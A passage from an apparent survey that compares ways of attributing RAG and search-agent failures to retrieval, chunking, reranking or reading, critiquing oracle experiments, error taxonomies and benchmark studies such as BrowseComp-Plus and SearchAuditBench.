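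The last term comes from questions where retrieval had already succeeded. The weaker reader from the earlier table has $r=0.8$, $a=0.6$ and $b=0.2$. If it would score $a^*=0.8$ without distractors, the oracle raises its accuracy from 0.52 to 0.80. Of that 0.28 gain, only 0.12 comes from questions where evidence was missing, and the other 0.16 comes from questions where the reader already had it. A researcher who attributes the whole gain to retrieval would be wrong about more than half of it. Adding the missing gold documents while leaving the distractors in the prompt would avoid most of this problem.

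The same effect appears in people. *Strategic Navigation or Stochastic Search?* (2026) introduced MADQA, a benchmark of 2,250 questions, 500 of them in the test set, about 800 PDF documents such as financial reports and government forms. People who searched the documents with BM25 answered 82.2% correctly, and people who received the right pages answered 99.4%. But many of the searchers' mistakes were in comprehension rather than retrieval. They overlooked a negation, for example, or mistook the person who signed a document for the one who approved it. Such mistakes made up 64% of the human errors on the 53 questions that people missed and Google's Gemini 3 Pro answered correctly, and they almost disappeared when people had only the right pages to read.

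Gemini 3 Pro, the best agent on MADQA, scored 82.2% with BM25 search. The paper compares this with the 99.4% scored by people who had the right pages, and concludes that retrieval, not reasoning, is the main bottleneck. But the comparison changes the reader from a model to people as well as changing the retrieval. The gap of about 17 points is a fair estimate of what perfect retrieval does for people, and the results don't include a test of Gemini with the right pages supplied.

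Gemini's errors suggest that it would still have misread some pages. On the 54 questions that only people answered correctly, 43% of its failures were retrieval failures and 43% were comprehension failures. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which scored 80.6%, retrieved the wrong document in 4.0% of all its answers and misread the right page in 8.6%. A figure caption in the same paper describes retrieval as "largely solved for top systems", which is hard to reconcile with the paper's main conclusion.

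The choice of test questions also affects the size of the gap. The MADQA team reserved a fifth of the test set for questions that no model had solved at the time. That alone would keep similar models near 80%, so a plateau at that level is weak evidence about the limits of search.

### Changing the results while the agent is searching

An oracle can also supply the right documents while an agent is still searching. In the earlier question about the founding date of the university where the scientist Michael Jordan earned his doctorate, an agent's first search might return only basketball pages, leading it to search next for the University of North Carolina. If a researcher waits until the run is finished to replace the first results with the scientist's page and ask for a new answer, the second search is still about North Carolina. The agent can search for San Diego instead if it gets the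 scientist's page during the run. Replacing documents afterwards therefore misses the harm that a bad result causes through later queries.

In *CoSearch* (Zeng, Collins and colleagues, 2026), an oracle reordered the search results during the run. At each step, the retriever fetched 50 passages from Wikipedia and the agent saw five. The oracle moved any of the 50 that contained the correct answer to the top, and if none did, it left the order alone. Across seven question sets, this raised average F1 from 0.546 to 0.626 for an agent with 7 billion parameters and from 0.440 to 0.558 for one with 3 billion. The larger agent averaged 1.66 searches per question with the oracle and 2.62 with an ordinary trained reranker.

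These gains are much smaller than on BrowseComp-Plus, partly because this oracle can only reorder passages that the retriever has already found. It therefore measures the loss from poor ranking but not from failing to fetch a passage. The agent still has to write its own queries and usually still sees some distractors. Zeng and colleagues also plot the oracle system's progress over training, so the agent may have learned to search differently when it could rely on better results.

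The oracle also promotes only passages that contain the final answer. In the Jordan example, that means passages containing "1960", the year the university was founded. The page about the scientist probably doesn't mention that year, so the first search would go as badly as before, and a page about a 1960 basketball season could move to the top. Zeng and colleagues call their oracle an upper bound on ranking, but on 2WikiMultiHopQA, a set of multi-step questions, it scored 0.584 with the larger agent, slightly below the 0.587 of their trained reranker. A better oracle would also promote the passages needed for the intermediate steps, but someone would have to label them.

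### When the labels are incomplete

Human labels avoid chance matches, but they miss relevant documents because nobody can read 100,000 documents for each of 830 questions. Chen, Ma and colleagues acknowledge that their collection may contain relevant documents that they didn't label. The problem grows with the size of the collection. *CORE* also tested agents on a larger version of BrowseComp-Plus in which many documents state the same facts. Every system's accuracy on this version was well above its evidence recall, because an agent can answer from a few documents without finding all the others that state the same facts.

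Missing labels make retrieval look worse than it is. If an agent reads an unlabelled page that contains the answer and misunderstands it, a researcher who relies on the labels will record a retrieval failure. If the agent answers correctly from that page, the researcher may credit the model's parametric knowledge. The choice of label set also matters. *Diagnosing Search Behavior and Failure Modes in Long-Horizon Search Agents* (2026), a study of six agents on BrowseComp-Plus, uses the evidence labels for some analyses and the gold labels for others.

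Missing labels have less effect on the accuracy of a reader that receives the labelled documents, because those documents only have to be enough to answer the question. Its accuracy depends more on which questions the researchers kept. Chen, Ma and colleagues dropped 436 of BrowseComp's 1,266 questions, some because o3 proposed no usable pages and others because the annotators couldn't find the missing evidence in a reasonable time. They also dropped questions that needed Google Maps or had several valid answers. One faulty question was written as if a book's author and an actor with the same name were one person. Removing such questions makes the benchmark fairer, but the 93.5% then applies only to questions whose evidence somebody had already found.

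*LiveBrowseComp* (2026) used the opposite design and removed every evidence and gold document from the BrowseComp-Plus index, leaving only the distractors and other irrelevant pages. This directly estimates $b$, the accuracy without the evidence, for an agent that can still search. Incomplete labels can distort this test too, because any relevant page the annotators missed stays in the index, and an answer taken from it would look like a guess or something the model remembered.

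## Failed answers sorted by the stage that caused them

Researchers can also collect a system's wrong answers and work out which stage caused each one, without changing the system to see what improves. Developers like this approach because it points to a part they can repair. It requires a record of intermediate results and a rule for choosing between stages when more than one went wrong.

Barnett, Kurniawan and colleagues (2024) built three systems, for research papers, university teaching and biomedical questions, and published an early list of causes in *Seven Failure Points When Engineering a Retrieval Augmented Generation System*. Two of the seven failures happen during search, when the document with the answer ranks too low for the retriever to return it, or the system retrieves it but leaves it out of the prompt. In another, the collection has no answer but the system gives one anyway.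 In the other four, the reader misses the answer in the prompt, ignores the requested format, answers at the wrong level of detail or gives an incomplete answer. The researchers didn't count how often each failure occurred.

*Classifying and Addressing the Diversity of Errors in Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems* (Leung, Belbahri and colleagues, 2025) uses a longer list of error types and counts the errors. The system it tests splits documents into 128-token chunks, fetches eight chunks with an embedding retriever, keeps the five that a reranker ranks highest, and has Llama-3-8B write the answer. The researchers ran it on the 3,108 English questions of DragonBall, a test set about documents such as company reports, court judgments and hospital records. GPT-4o compared the system's answers with the reference answers and marked 832 (27%) as wrong. An automatic method then assigned each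 wrong answer one of sixteen error types.

| Stage | Error type | What goes wrong | Errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chunking | Overchunking | Chunks are too small to hold a complete fact | 0 |
| | Underchunking | Chunks are so large that they mix topics | 32 |
| | Context mismatch | A break separates a fact from the words that give its context | 207 |
| Retrieval | Missed retrieval | The retriever doesn't return the relevant chunks | 229 |
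| | Low relevance | The results relate only loosely to the question | 33 |
| | Semantic drift | The results match keywords but not the intent | 0 |
| Reranking | Low recall | A needed chunk ends up below the cut-off | 53 |
| | Low precision | Irrelevant chunks end up near the top | 6 |
| Generation | Abstention failure | The reader answers when it should decline | 6 |
| | Fabricated content | The answer has no support in the chunks | 34 |
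| | Parametric overreliance | The reader uses parametric knowledge instead of the chunks | 4 |
| | Incomplete answer | The answer lacks important details | 17 |
| | Misinterpretation | The reader misreads or misuses a chunk | 178 |
| | Contextual misalignment | The answer is true but doesn't address the question | 14 |
| | Chronological inconsistency | The answer confuses dates or their order | 3 |
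| | Numerical error | The answer contains a wrong figure or calculation | 16 |

By stage, 239 errors occurred in chunking (28.7%, although the paper prints 29.7%), 262 in retrieval (31.5%), 59 in reranking (7.1%) and 272 in generation (32.7%). Three of the sixteen error types account for almost three quarters of the total, while fabrication, which gets most of the public attention, accounts for 4%.

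### How the automatic method picks a stage

The method first has to know which chunks contain the evidence. DragonBall marks only the right document, so GPT-4o-mini picks the necessary chunks from it ten times, and the method keeps those picked more than eight times. With these gold chunks, it works backwards from the answer:

1. If more than half of the gold chunks reached the reader, it is a generation error. The same applies if there are no gold chunks, because the question then probably has no answer in the collection.
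2. Otherwise, if the reranker dropped a gold chunk that the retriever had found, it is a reranking error.
3. Otherwise, GPT-4o-mini lists the concepts in the question and checks whether each appears in a gold chunk. If fewer than 80% do, it is a chunking error.
4. Whatever remains is a retrieval error.

GPT-4o-mini then chooses an error type within that stage, again ten times, and the most frequent choice goes into the table.

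One of the court questions is whether H. Price or G. Torres received the longer sentence. Price got eight years and Torres four. The retriever found the chunk with Price's sentence, but the reranker ranked it too low to reach the reader, which answered that Torres's sentence was longer and added that the context didn't mention Price's. If Price's and Torres's sentences are in separate chunks, exactly half of the gold chunks reached the reader, so the method moves on to step 2 and attributes the error to the reranker. If the evidence had been spread over three chunks and the reranker had dropped only one, step 1 would have attributed the error to the reader. The reader also erred by comparing the two sentences after seeing only one, but the method records a single cause.

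Another question was why the Philippines is prone to typhoons. The answer is in a chunk that begins "In addition, the country faces the Pacific Ocean" and never names the Philippines. The retriever missed it and returned the chunk before it, which attributes the country's natural disasters to its location, and the reader gave a vague answer about geography and climate. Leung and colleagues classify this as a context mismatch because the break between the chunks left the second one without the country's name. Under their rule, this label applies only if the second chunk is the only gold chunk. If the first is also gold, "Philippines" does appear in the gold chunks, and the failure counts as a retrieval error. Either label is defensible, since a better retriever or better chunking could have fixed the problem.

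### How often people agree with the labels

Leung and colleagues checked 406 of the 832 cases by hand and confirmed that 377 of the answers were wrong. Their labels for these 377 matched the automatic method's on the stage 57.8% of the time and on the exact error type 40.3% of the time. Random labels with the same totals per stage would have matched on the stage about 28% of the time.

People assigned 93 errors to the generator and the automatic method assigned it 122, but only 62 errors were in both groups. People attributed another 40 of the method's 122 generation errors to retrieval. Overall, people assigned 43% of the errors to retrieval and 25% to generation, whereas the method assigned 34% and 32%. A developer using the human labels would start with the retriever, but would have little reason to choose it over the generator if using the automatic labels.

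Much of this disagreement probably comes from the instructions. The annotators chose the earliest stage that had gone wrong, while the method checks the last stage first and assigns the error there if the reader had most of the evidence. When the reader receives only two of three gold chunks, an annotator can attribute the failure to the retriever for missing the third, but the method attributes it to the reader.

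Leung and colleagues also had a language model examine the stages in order, starting with chunking, but agreement with their own labels fell to 47.5%. That version didn't identify any chunking errors correctly, because it is hard to judge a chunk without seeing what happened to it later. Asking for the error type in a single prompt gave 41.1% agreement. They kept the version that agreed best with their labels, so its agreement on new cases could be somewhat lower. They also don't report how often two annotators agreed, so it is unclear how much of the disagreement comes from the method.

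The human and automatic labels agree more often when chunking, retrieval and reranking count as one group. They then match in 76% of the 377 cases, although random labels would match in 59%. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) reports 91% for a two-way rule that attributes the error to retrieval when the retrieved text lacks the needed facts, and to the reader when the text has them but doesn't support the answer. However, that test used 600 simulated wrong answers, each with one planted cause, while real failures like the one about Price and Torres often have more than one cause.

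Other methods draw the boundaries between stages differently. In *RAGExplorer*, Tian, Feng and colleagues (2026) turned Barnett and colleagues' list into a sequence of checks that tests retrieval before reading. It attributes a wrong answer to the search stages if fewer than 70% of the evidence sentences reached the reader. Suppose a question needs five pieces of evidence, each a sentence in its own chunk, and only three reach the reader. A wrong answer then counts as a retrieval or ranking failure under Tian and colleagues' rule, but as a reader failure under Leung and colleagues' rule. Tian and colleagues chose 70% rather than 100% because systems often answer correctly from partial evidence.

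*From Logs to Faults* (2026) allows more than one faulty stage per run. Two language models examine every stage of 3,134 runs, and a stage counts as faulty if it introduces a new fault, whether or not that fault changed the answer. This works well when both the reranker and the reader made mistakes, but the percentages for the stages no longer add up to 100%.

Systems that search repeatedly have more stages that can fail. *FAIR-RAG* (2025) attributes 32.5% of such a system's errors to retrieval, 31.0% to generation and 36.5% to the logic that decides what to do next. It is also harder to tell where an error began. In *When Failures Propagate*, Pothuru, Setty and Vidra (2026) planted faults at known steps of three-step questions. One common kind of diagnosis attributed 96 of 100 failures to the first step, although only 43 began there.

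### How the shares change after a repair

Leung and colleagues used their labels to improve the system. Since most chunking errors came from arbitrary breaks, they cut the documents at sentence boundaries instead. They also retrieved more chunks and passed more of them to the reader. Wrong answers fell from 832 to 534, which raised accuracy from 73% to 83%.

After the repair, chunking errors fell from 239 to 88, retrieval errors from 262 to 130 and reranking errors from 59 to 28. Generation errors rose slightly, from 272 to 288, or from 8.8% to 9.3% of all questions. Their share of all errors rose much more, from 32.7% to 53.9%, mainly because there were fewer errors at the other stages.

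Even the small rise doesn't show that the reader got worse, because the reader wasn't working on the same cases. It may still misinterpret a chunk that was previously missing, and the method then counts the failure as a generation error instead of a retrieval error. Additional chunks can also lead the reader to a wrong answer. Leung and colleagues don't report how individual questions moved between categories, and they changed the chunking and the length of the lists together, so the effect of each change is unknown.

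Tian and colleagues followed individual questions and found that the share of failures from each stage can change while accuracy hardly moves. An engineer using their tool compared a system whose chunks overlapped by 200 tokens with one whose chunks didn't overlap. The system without overlap more often found the evidence but ranked it too low to reach the reader. Both systems were about equally accurate, so overlap seemed to make no difference on average, but the failure labels indicated that a reranker might help the system without overlap.

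In *A Systems-Level Analysis of Sensitivity, Robustness, and Stability in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Muthyam (2026) compared retrieving two chunks with retrieving five on 500 SQuAD questions. The retriever missed the right paragraph for 27% of questions with two chunks and 17% with five, but the share of answers that failed exact match rose from 55% to 63%. Retrieval misses could therefore account for at most about half of the wrong answers with two chunks and about a quarter with five. The reader model was small and had a limit of 512 tokens, so some of the extra text may not have fitted. A modern reader model would probably lose less accuracy from the added chunks.

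### How the shares change with the questions

Leung and colleagues also ran nearly the same pipeline on the Chinese part of DragonBall and on CLAPnq, a set of real questions about Wikipedia articles. The percentages in the table are shares of the wrong answers.

| | DragonBall, English | English, after repair | DragonBall, Chinese | CLAPnq |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions | 3,108 | 3,108 | 3,601 | 4,946 |
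| Wrong answers | 832 | 534 | 1,284 | 1,222 |
| Chunking | 28.7% | 16.5% | 15.1% | 0% |
| Retrieval | 31.5% | 24.3% | 25.0% | 21.7% |
| Reranking | 7.1% | 5.2% | 31.1% | 2.0% |
| Generation | 32.7% | 53.9% | 28.8% | 76.4% |

CLAPnq has no chunking errors because its annotators had already divided the articles into self-contained passages. Generation accounts for three quarters of its errors, and half of all its errors are misinterpretations. Reranking causes the largest share of errors in Chinese, although it is a minor problem in English. The same reranker was used for both languages and may be worse at Chinese, but the chunk size also differed. Only the English DragonBall labels were checked against human ones, so the differences between columns could partly reflect the labelling method.

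All of these results come from an 8-billion-parameter reader released in 2024. *IRB* (2026) tested frontier models on automatically generated factual questions and found that they answered well whenever all the gold documents were among the top five results. A frontier reader would probably make fewer generation errors, so retrieval would account for a larger share of the failures even if the retriever stayed the same.

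*Failing Forward* found that three groups of difficult web-search queries overlapped little more than chance would predict. The groups were the quarter of queries with the worst retrieval results, the quarter with the worst generated answers, and the quarter on which language models and people disagreed most about relevance. About half of the queries in each group were in neither of the others, compared with the 56% expected if the groups were unrelated. But the models wrote their answers without any retrieved text, so the result concerns their stored knowledge rather than their ability to interpret retrieved text. A query that is hard to search for could still have evidence that is hard to interpret.

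### Medical guidelines and legal complaints

*Failure analysis of RAG in healthcare* (Apawti, 2026), a bachelor's thesis at Delft University of Technology, adapted the taxonomy to questions about Dutch guidelines for general practitioners. About 195 questions were factual, such as the criteria for a diagnosis, and about as many described a patient. Missed retrieval affected 31% of the patient cases and 10% of the factual questions. Fabrication affected 30% of the patient cases and 14% of the factual questions, where it was the most common problem.

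These are percentages of all questions, and one question can have several labels, so they aren't comparable with the shares Leung and colleagues report. Among the questions with at least one label, missed retrieval affected about a third of the factual ones and half of the patient cases. Fabrication was about equally common in both, at just under half. This only partly supports the shift from generation problems to retrieval problems that Apawti describes, since retrieval problems became relatively more common but fabrication didn't become much less common. Retrieval probably missed more in the patient cases because those questions describe symptoms, while the guidelines are organised by diagnosis.

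The labels also overlap heavily. Of the 61 patient cases with missed retrieval, 38 also had fabricated content. If each case were labeled only with its earliest fault, about two thirds of the 58 fabrications would become retrieval failures. An answer counts as fabricated if the retrieved text supports less than 80% of its claims, so a correct answer that the reader model recalled from memory could count too. A language model assigned all the labels, and Apawti had little time to check them by hand.

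Kim and Lee (2025), in *Where Does Legal AI Fail?*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion for law. They tested twelve combinations of retriever, reranker and reader using 1,039 questions that citizens had sent to South Korea's finance ministry and government experts' replies to them. For GPT-4o, they attribute about 72% of the wrong answers to misinterpreting the law and 26% to 28% to incorrect retrieval. They conclude that better retrieval alone wouldn't fix the main problem.

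Their own search results make that hard to accept. For 52% to 56% of the questions, depending on the retriever, the top 200 results included none of the legal provisions the experts had cited, and GPT-4o received only 20 results. Unless GPT-4o made far fewer mistakes on those questions than on the rest, it had none of the cited law for about half or more of its wrong answers. Some of the other provisions it received may have been relevant, since an expert needn't cite every law that applies, but that is unlikely to explain the whole difference.

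The labelling method probably explains more of it. The language model that judged the cause was given the question and the two answers but not the retrieved documents. It was told to choose "incorrect retrieval" if the answer relied on a wrong or non-existent law. If GPT-4o recalled the right law from training but misapplied it, the judge would choose "misinterpretation" even if the search had found nothing useful. With EXAONE, a Korean model, switching rerankers raised the share of failures blamed on retrieval from 38% to 60%, while the share of cited provisions reaching the reader stayed at 29%. The label therefore can't be measuring retrieval alone.

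Kim and Lee also report, on thin evidence, that finding more of the relevant law can make answers worse. They compared the correctness of answers with the share of cited provisions in the top 200 results, but the model answering the question always received 20 documents, so a higher share didn't give it more text. The negative link was statistically significant in only two of the twelve combinations. Better ranking of the 20 documents was more consistently associated with better answers, at least for GPT-4o.

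Kim, Sohn and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medicine*, had people judge each stage separately instead of choosing one stage to blame. For 200 medical questions, they listed 1,924 facts that a good answer must include. Eighteen medical experts then checked whether the retrieved passages contained each fact, whether the model cited those passages and whether the answer included the fact. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, agreement between the experts was 0.76 for the relevance of passages and 0.51 for the accuracy of the answers' statements. The experts often disagreed about whether a statement was wrong, even though they didn't have to name a cause.

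The top 16 passages contained only 41% of the required facts. GPT-4o included 67% of the facts when it received and cited evidence for them, 59% when it received evidence but didn't cite it, and 56% when the passages contained no evidence. By these figures, roughly 64% of the facts it left out were missing from the passages. But if it had included 67% of the facts missing from the passages, its omissions would have fallen by only about 15%, because it already included many of those facts without retrieved evidence and left out a third of the facts it had cited evidence for.

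## Where search agents go wrong over long searches

An early mistake can spoil a search agent's later queries, which makes it difficult to assign a failure to one stage. Two studies from August 2026 reached nearly opposite conclusions about the main cause of failure. Liu, Zhu and colleagues found in *Diagnosing Search Behavior and Failure Modes in Long-Horizon Search Agents* that agents fail mostly because they never retrieve the right document. Liang, Liu and colleagues concluded in *SearchAuditor* that agents fail mostly by mishandling what they have retrieved.

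### Failures counted by missing documents

Liu and colleagues tested six open-weight models on the 830 questions of BrowseComp-Plus. Every agent used the same embedding retriever, which returned five excerpts per search, and could also open whole documents. For each failed run, including those that stopped without an answer, the researchers checked whether any gold document had appeared in the search results. They counted the run as a retrieval failure if none had, and as a reading failure otherwise.

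| Agent | Accuracy | Gold documents found | Runs without an answer | Median searches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 38.0% | 52.0% | 12.8% | 33 |
| Tongyi DeepResearch | 52.2% | 64.2% | 38.0% | 30 |
| Qwen3.5-35B | 55.2% | 63.0% | 1.3% | 19 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 68.6% | 75.4% | 0.7% | 21 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 69.2% | 78.2% | 16.5% | 22 |
| GLM 5.1 | 74.1% | 78.7% | 9.8% | 14 |

In 51.6% to 64.1% of their failed runs, five of the six agents never retrieved a gold document. For the sixth, Kimi K2.6, the figure was 48.0%. In more than half of each agent's retrieval failures, the agent also hadn't found a document that supported any of the other clues, so it was probably searching in the wrong area.

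Some questions are harder than others, so Liu and colleagues also compared agents on the same question. On 366 questions, some agents found a gold document and others didn't. Those that found one answered correctly 73.8% of the time, compared with 2.2% for those that didn't.

Reading the document may not explain all of that gap. An agent can guess the answer, then search for it by name and retrieve the gold document as confirmation. According to *LiveBrowseComp*, agents on the original BrowseComp based more than half of their queries on their own hypotheses rather than on leads in the results. Still, the 2.2% shows that agents rarely reached a correct answer without retrieving a gold document at some point.

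Liu and colleagues also ran an oracle experiment, in which they gave the evidence documents directly to GPT-4o. It answered 87.5% of the questions correctly, while the six agents averaged 59.5%. The researchers acknowledge that GPT-4o also replaced the agents' own models, so the 28-point difference can't be attributed to retrieval alone. GPT-4.1 did better on the same questions, scoring 93.5% in an oracle experiment by Chen and colleagues.

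Liu and colleagues attribute the documents that agents miss to the queries the agents write. All six agents used the same retriever, yet they found between 52.0% and 78.7% of the gold documents, so the retriever can't explain the spread. The number of searches can't explain it either, since gpt-oss-120b made more than twice as many as GLM 5.1 and found far fewer gold documents. It also repeated almost the same query in 5.0% of its moves, while GLM 5.1 practically never did.

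This explains well why agents differ from one another, but it doesn't rule out the retriever as a source of error. Even GLM 5.1 missed a fifth of the gold documents, and Chen and colleagues had already shown that GPT-5 found much more of the evidence with embeddings than with BM25. Better queries may also help little when the retriever ranks by the wrong kind of similarity. *ScholarCatalyst* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) asked systems to find earlier papers that could have inspired a research project. Such papers often have little surface similarity to the research question. An agent that searched with Google's Gemini embeddings placed 42% of the right papers in its top 20, compared with about 44% for the same embeddings without an agent.

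Liu and colleagues repeated their main experiment on the open web, with four of the agents and 200 BrowseComp questions. Retrieval failures made up 68% to 88% of the errors. The web has no gold labels, so a language model judged whether the facts an agent had gathered were enough to answer the question. This test is stricter, because finding the page with the answer but no support for the other clues would count as a reading failure on BrowseComp-Plus but as a retrieval failure here. The higher percentages therefore don't necessarily mean that searching the web is harder.

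### Failures labelled by the earliest mistake

Liang and colleagues ran eight open-weight agents with web search on five sets of difficult questions. They used the wrong answers to build SearchAuditBench, a collection of 1,243 failed runs. The average run has 73 messages and about 65,000 tokens, so Claude Opus 4.6 first suggested where each run might have gone wrong, and a human annotator accepted, corrected or rejected its suggestions. The annotator marked the earliest decision that led to the failure, then chose one of six causes.

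| Cause | What the agent did | Failures | Share | Median position in the run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Candidate mismanagement | Chose, rejected or compared possible answers badly | 338 | 27.2% | 50% |
| Search coverage gap | Never looked for the key evidence | 284 | 22.8% | 40% |
| Constraint neglect | Accepted an answer that broke a condition in the question | 238 | 19.1% | 84% |
| Unverified source reliance | Trusted a source without checking it | 205 | 16.5% | 59% |
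| Entity-relation misbinding | Attached a fact to the wrong entity or relation | 141 | 11.3% | 62% |
| Unsupported answer | Answered without evidence, for no more specific reason | 37 | 3.0% | 100% |

Liang and colleagues conclude that the main bottleneck is using evidence, not retrieving it, because the agent had failed to look for the evidence in only 22.8% of cases. In the largest group of errors, the agent mishandled candidate answers, for example by settling on a person who matched only the most obvious clues. In 11.3% of cases, it attached facts to the wrong entity, sometimes by mixing up people with the same name or crediting one organisation with what another had done.

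Some of these failures have little to do with retrieval. One question asks for the smallest cube number that is the sum of two different positive cubes in two different ways. No such number exists, because Fermat's last theorem implies that a cube can't be the sum of two positive cubes. An agent called OpenResearcher noted at the start that 1729, the smallest number with two such sums, isn't a cube. After several searches, it decided that "cube number" might be meant loosely and answered 1729 anyway.

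### Why the figures differ

In other runs, the two ways of counting can give different results. Kimi K2.6 had to identify a person from a 2016 remark about dreaming of life in America, a 2022 news article and some details about the person's spouse. Its first search returned a fragment from a crossword-solving site that mentioned a South Sudanese economist. Kimi K2.6 then narrowed its searches to South Sudanese economists and named the wrong person. Liang and colleagues labelled this as reliance on an unverified source. If the news article about the right person never appeared in the results, Liu and colleagues' rule would count the run as a retrieval failure. Both labels would then be correct, because trusting the fragment led the agent to miss the article.

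Data from SearchAuditBench suggest that such cases are common. The correct answer appeared word for word in the retrieved text in only 25.0% of failures. The figure was 35.6% for candidate errors and 12.4% for coverage gaps. It follows that in about 55% of all failures, the correct answer never appeared word for word, yet the annotators blamed something other than a missing search.

Word matching is a crude test, and it misses answers that an agent has to calculate or that are worded differently on the page. But it would have to miss a great many answers for the 25% figure to be consistent with retrieval being a minor problem.

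*NoteVQA* (Jiang, Zhan and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar contrast within a single study. The researchers tested Qwen3.5-397B on 252 questions that people had posted online with photos. Web search corrected 33 of the model's wrong answers and introduced 28 new ones. Another instance of the same model classified the 157 failed search runs, attributing 70.7% to loops in which the agent adopted a wrong hypothesis and kept looking for support, and only 7.0% to insufficient text search. Yet by the researchers' count, only about two of the 1,623 searches and 19 of the 334 page visits produced useful evidence. If the failures were classified by what the agent had found, most would be retrieval failures.

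A wrong guess in the question can keep an agent from finding evidence for the right answer. Xiao and Yu (2026), in *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents*, wrote small collections of documents about fictional people and events, so that no model could know the answers in advance. In some runs, the user added a wrong guess to the question and asked the agent to check it. With the guess added, the share of GPT-5.6 Luna's runs that retrieved any document supporting the right answer fell by 55.5 percentage points, and its accuracy fell by 43.5 points. GPT-5.6 Sol had similar losses, of 41.0 and 42.0 points. Claude Haiku 4.5, GLM-5 and MiniMax M2.5 retrieved documents opposing the guess about as often as before but still lost 15 to 22 points of accuracy, so they failed at reading the evidence rather than finding it. Three larger Claude models showed no detectable loss.

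The size of the effect may not carry over to ordinary searches. The search tool matched keywords, so a query that repeated the wrong name favoured documents about that name. The guesses came from a user, and hypotheses that the agents formed themselves had smaller and less consistent effects. Pagadala, Rao and Ganguly (2026), in *Can Search Agents Correct Their Own Errors?*, ran a similar test on BrowseComp-Plus with an embedding retriever, using each model's own earlier wrong answer as the hint. The two agents they tested found at least as many gold documents with the hint as without it, perhaps because they would have produced those wrong answers anyway. An early wrong candidate can cause a retrieval failure, but nobody has measured how often this happens in ordinary use.

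Part of the disagreement comes from which runs the researchers kept. Liang and colleagues started with 1,674 wrong answers and discarded 431. They dropped some because the answer was acceptable after all, the question was faulty, part of the record was missing or no single mistake stood out. In other discarded runs, the search tool or the websites had failed and the evidence never appeared, which most researchers would call a retrieval failure. The paper doesn't give a count for each reason. But even if all 431 were retrieval failures, their share would rise only from 22.8% to 43%. Another 212 runs ended without a gradable answer. Counting those as retrieval failures too would give 49%, still below the range for five of the six agents on BrowseComp-Plus.

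Leaving out unfinished runs greatly lowers the share of retrieval failures for some agents. When Liu and colleagues did this, the share fell from 48.0% to 24.4% for Kimi K2.6 and from 56.9% to 39.0% for Tongyi DeepResearch. They explain Tongyi's drop by saying that many of its unfinished runs had already retrieved a gold document. But excluding those runs would have raised the share, and their figures imply that about 60% of Tongyi's unfinished runs had found no gold document.

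The studies also used different questions and mostly different agents. The BrowseComp-Plus collection holds the evidence for every question, while evidence on the web can be missing or out of reach. The labels in SearchAuditBench are also less certain than a count of documents. Only one annotator labelled each run, so we don't know how often two would have agreed, and Claude's suggestions may have influenced the annotators' choices. When Liang and colleagues had language models diagnose the same runs, the best system chose the annotator's cause in only 54.8% of cases. Some of that disagreement must be the system's own error, but the causes are probably also hard to tell apart.

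The two sets of figures are therefore compatible. Most failed runs probably never reached the right document, and in many of them the agent had first made a bad decision about something it had read. A developer who sees only the first fact might replace the retriever, but the agent would still search for the wrong person.

### How a wrong turn persists

The agents in SearchAuditBench made an average of 16.7 more tool calls after the decisive mistake, and 45.4% of all tool calls in the collection came after it. The collection contains only failed runs, so we can't tell from it how often agents make a similar mistake and recover.

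Liu and colleagues describe a question asking for the official bird of a state. The clues include the height of its capitol building, its population growth and the year its governor married, and one clue says the state borders a region of a neighbouring country. GLM 5.1 took that clue to mean the state could be outside the United States. It settled on Uttarakhand in India, interpreted the remaining clues to fit and answered "Himalayan monal". Kimi K2.6 checked one American state after another until it reached Idaho, whose bird is the mountain bluebird. The agents made almost the same number of searches, 38 and 37.

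Checking many candidates sometimes works worse. On another question, GLM 5.1 identified the right author and succeeded, while Kimi K2.6 kept guessing at the answer and failed after 90 searches. Across the benchmark, GLM 5.1 was right and Kimi K2.6 wrong on 109 questions, and the reverse happened on 68. Hsu and colleagues compared GPT-5.5 with Claude Opus 4.7 on the same benchmark and found that both sometimes guess a candidate from memory and search for it. A key difference was what each did when the guess was weak or wrong.

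Failed runs on BrowseComp-Plus were 1.9 to 2.9 times as long as successful ones, and most of the extra searches found nothing new. Agents found about half of their evidence in the first five searches. Liu and colleagues estimate that a limit of 20 searches would have kept 86% to 92% of each agent's correct answers, assuming that stopping early didn't change the answers. They see long searches mainly as a symptom of failure, because an agent keeps searching when it hasn't found the answer.

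Earlier searches can also make it harder for an agent to change direction. Xiao and Yu filled an agent's history with ten searches along a path that led nowhere, and compared this with ten neutral searches of equal length. Qwen3-Next found the productive path in 100% of runs with no history, 87% with the neutral history and only 23.5% with the dead-end history. Its drop was an outlier, as seven other models lost between 4 and 17 points and MiniMax M2.5 lost none. The agents searched collections of fewer than 30 documents, where a productive page is easier to find by chance than on the web.

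In visual search, *VistaHop* (2026) reports that three experts attributed 24.1% of 320 failed runs to drifting searches or unsupported evidence. The agents wrote vague queries or followed entities with similar names, and further searches strengthened the wrong line of inquiry.

### What more searching changes

Agents that search more seem to fail in different ways. Among the eight agents in SearchAuditBench, the median number of tool calls per failed run ranged from 5 to 75. Agents that searched little had coverage gaps in 29% to 33% of their failures, while agents that searched a lot had them in 16% to 19% (the correlation between amount of searching and share of coverage gaps was −0.88). More than half of the heavy searchers' failures were candidate errors or ignored conditions. Liang and colleagues conclude that extra searching moves failures to a later stage instead of removing them.

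The comparison covers eight different models, so something other than the number of searches could explain the result. An agent can also search at length without finding the evidence it needs. On BrowseComp-Plus, gpt-oss-120b searched the most and found the fewest gold documents.

Agents may find the correct answer and still fail to give it. In *ArcticSwarm* (2026), a team of GPT-5 agents attempted all 1,266 BrowseComp questions and failed on 335. In 169 of these failures, the team confidently gave a wrong answer, and in 64% of those the correct answer appeared in the record of the run. Another 106 ended without a definite answer, and 56% of those records contained the correct one. Both percentages are far above the 25% in SearchAuditBench, although a team that reads more text will also come across the correct answer more often by chance.

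An agent can also find a document without reading it, because it usually sees only a short excerpt in the results and has to decide whether to open the page. In one run described in *Search, Inspect, Fetch* (2026), the correct answer was the Taj-ul-Masajid, a mosque in India. The results listed three of the four gold pages, but the agent instead opened parts of a general list of the largest mosques and answered "Faisal Mosque". The paper classes this as a selection failure, separate from retrieval and reading failures. Under the rule Liu and colleagues used, it would be a reading failure, even though the agent never opened a gold page.

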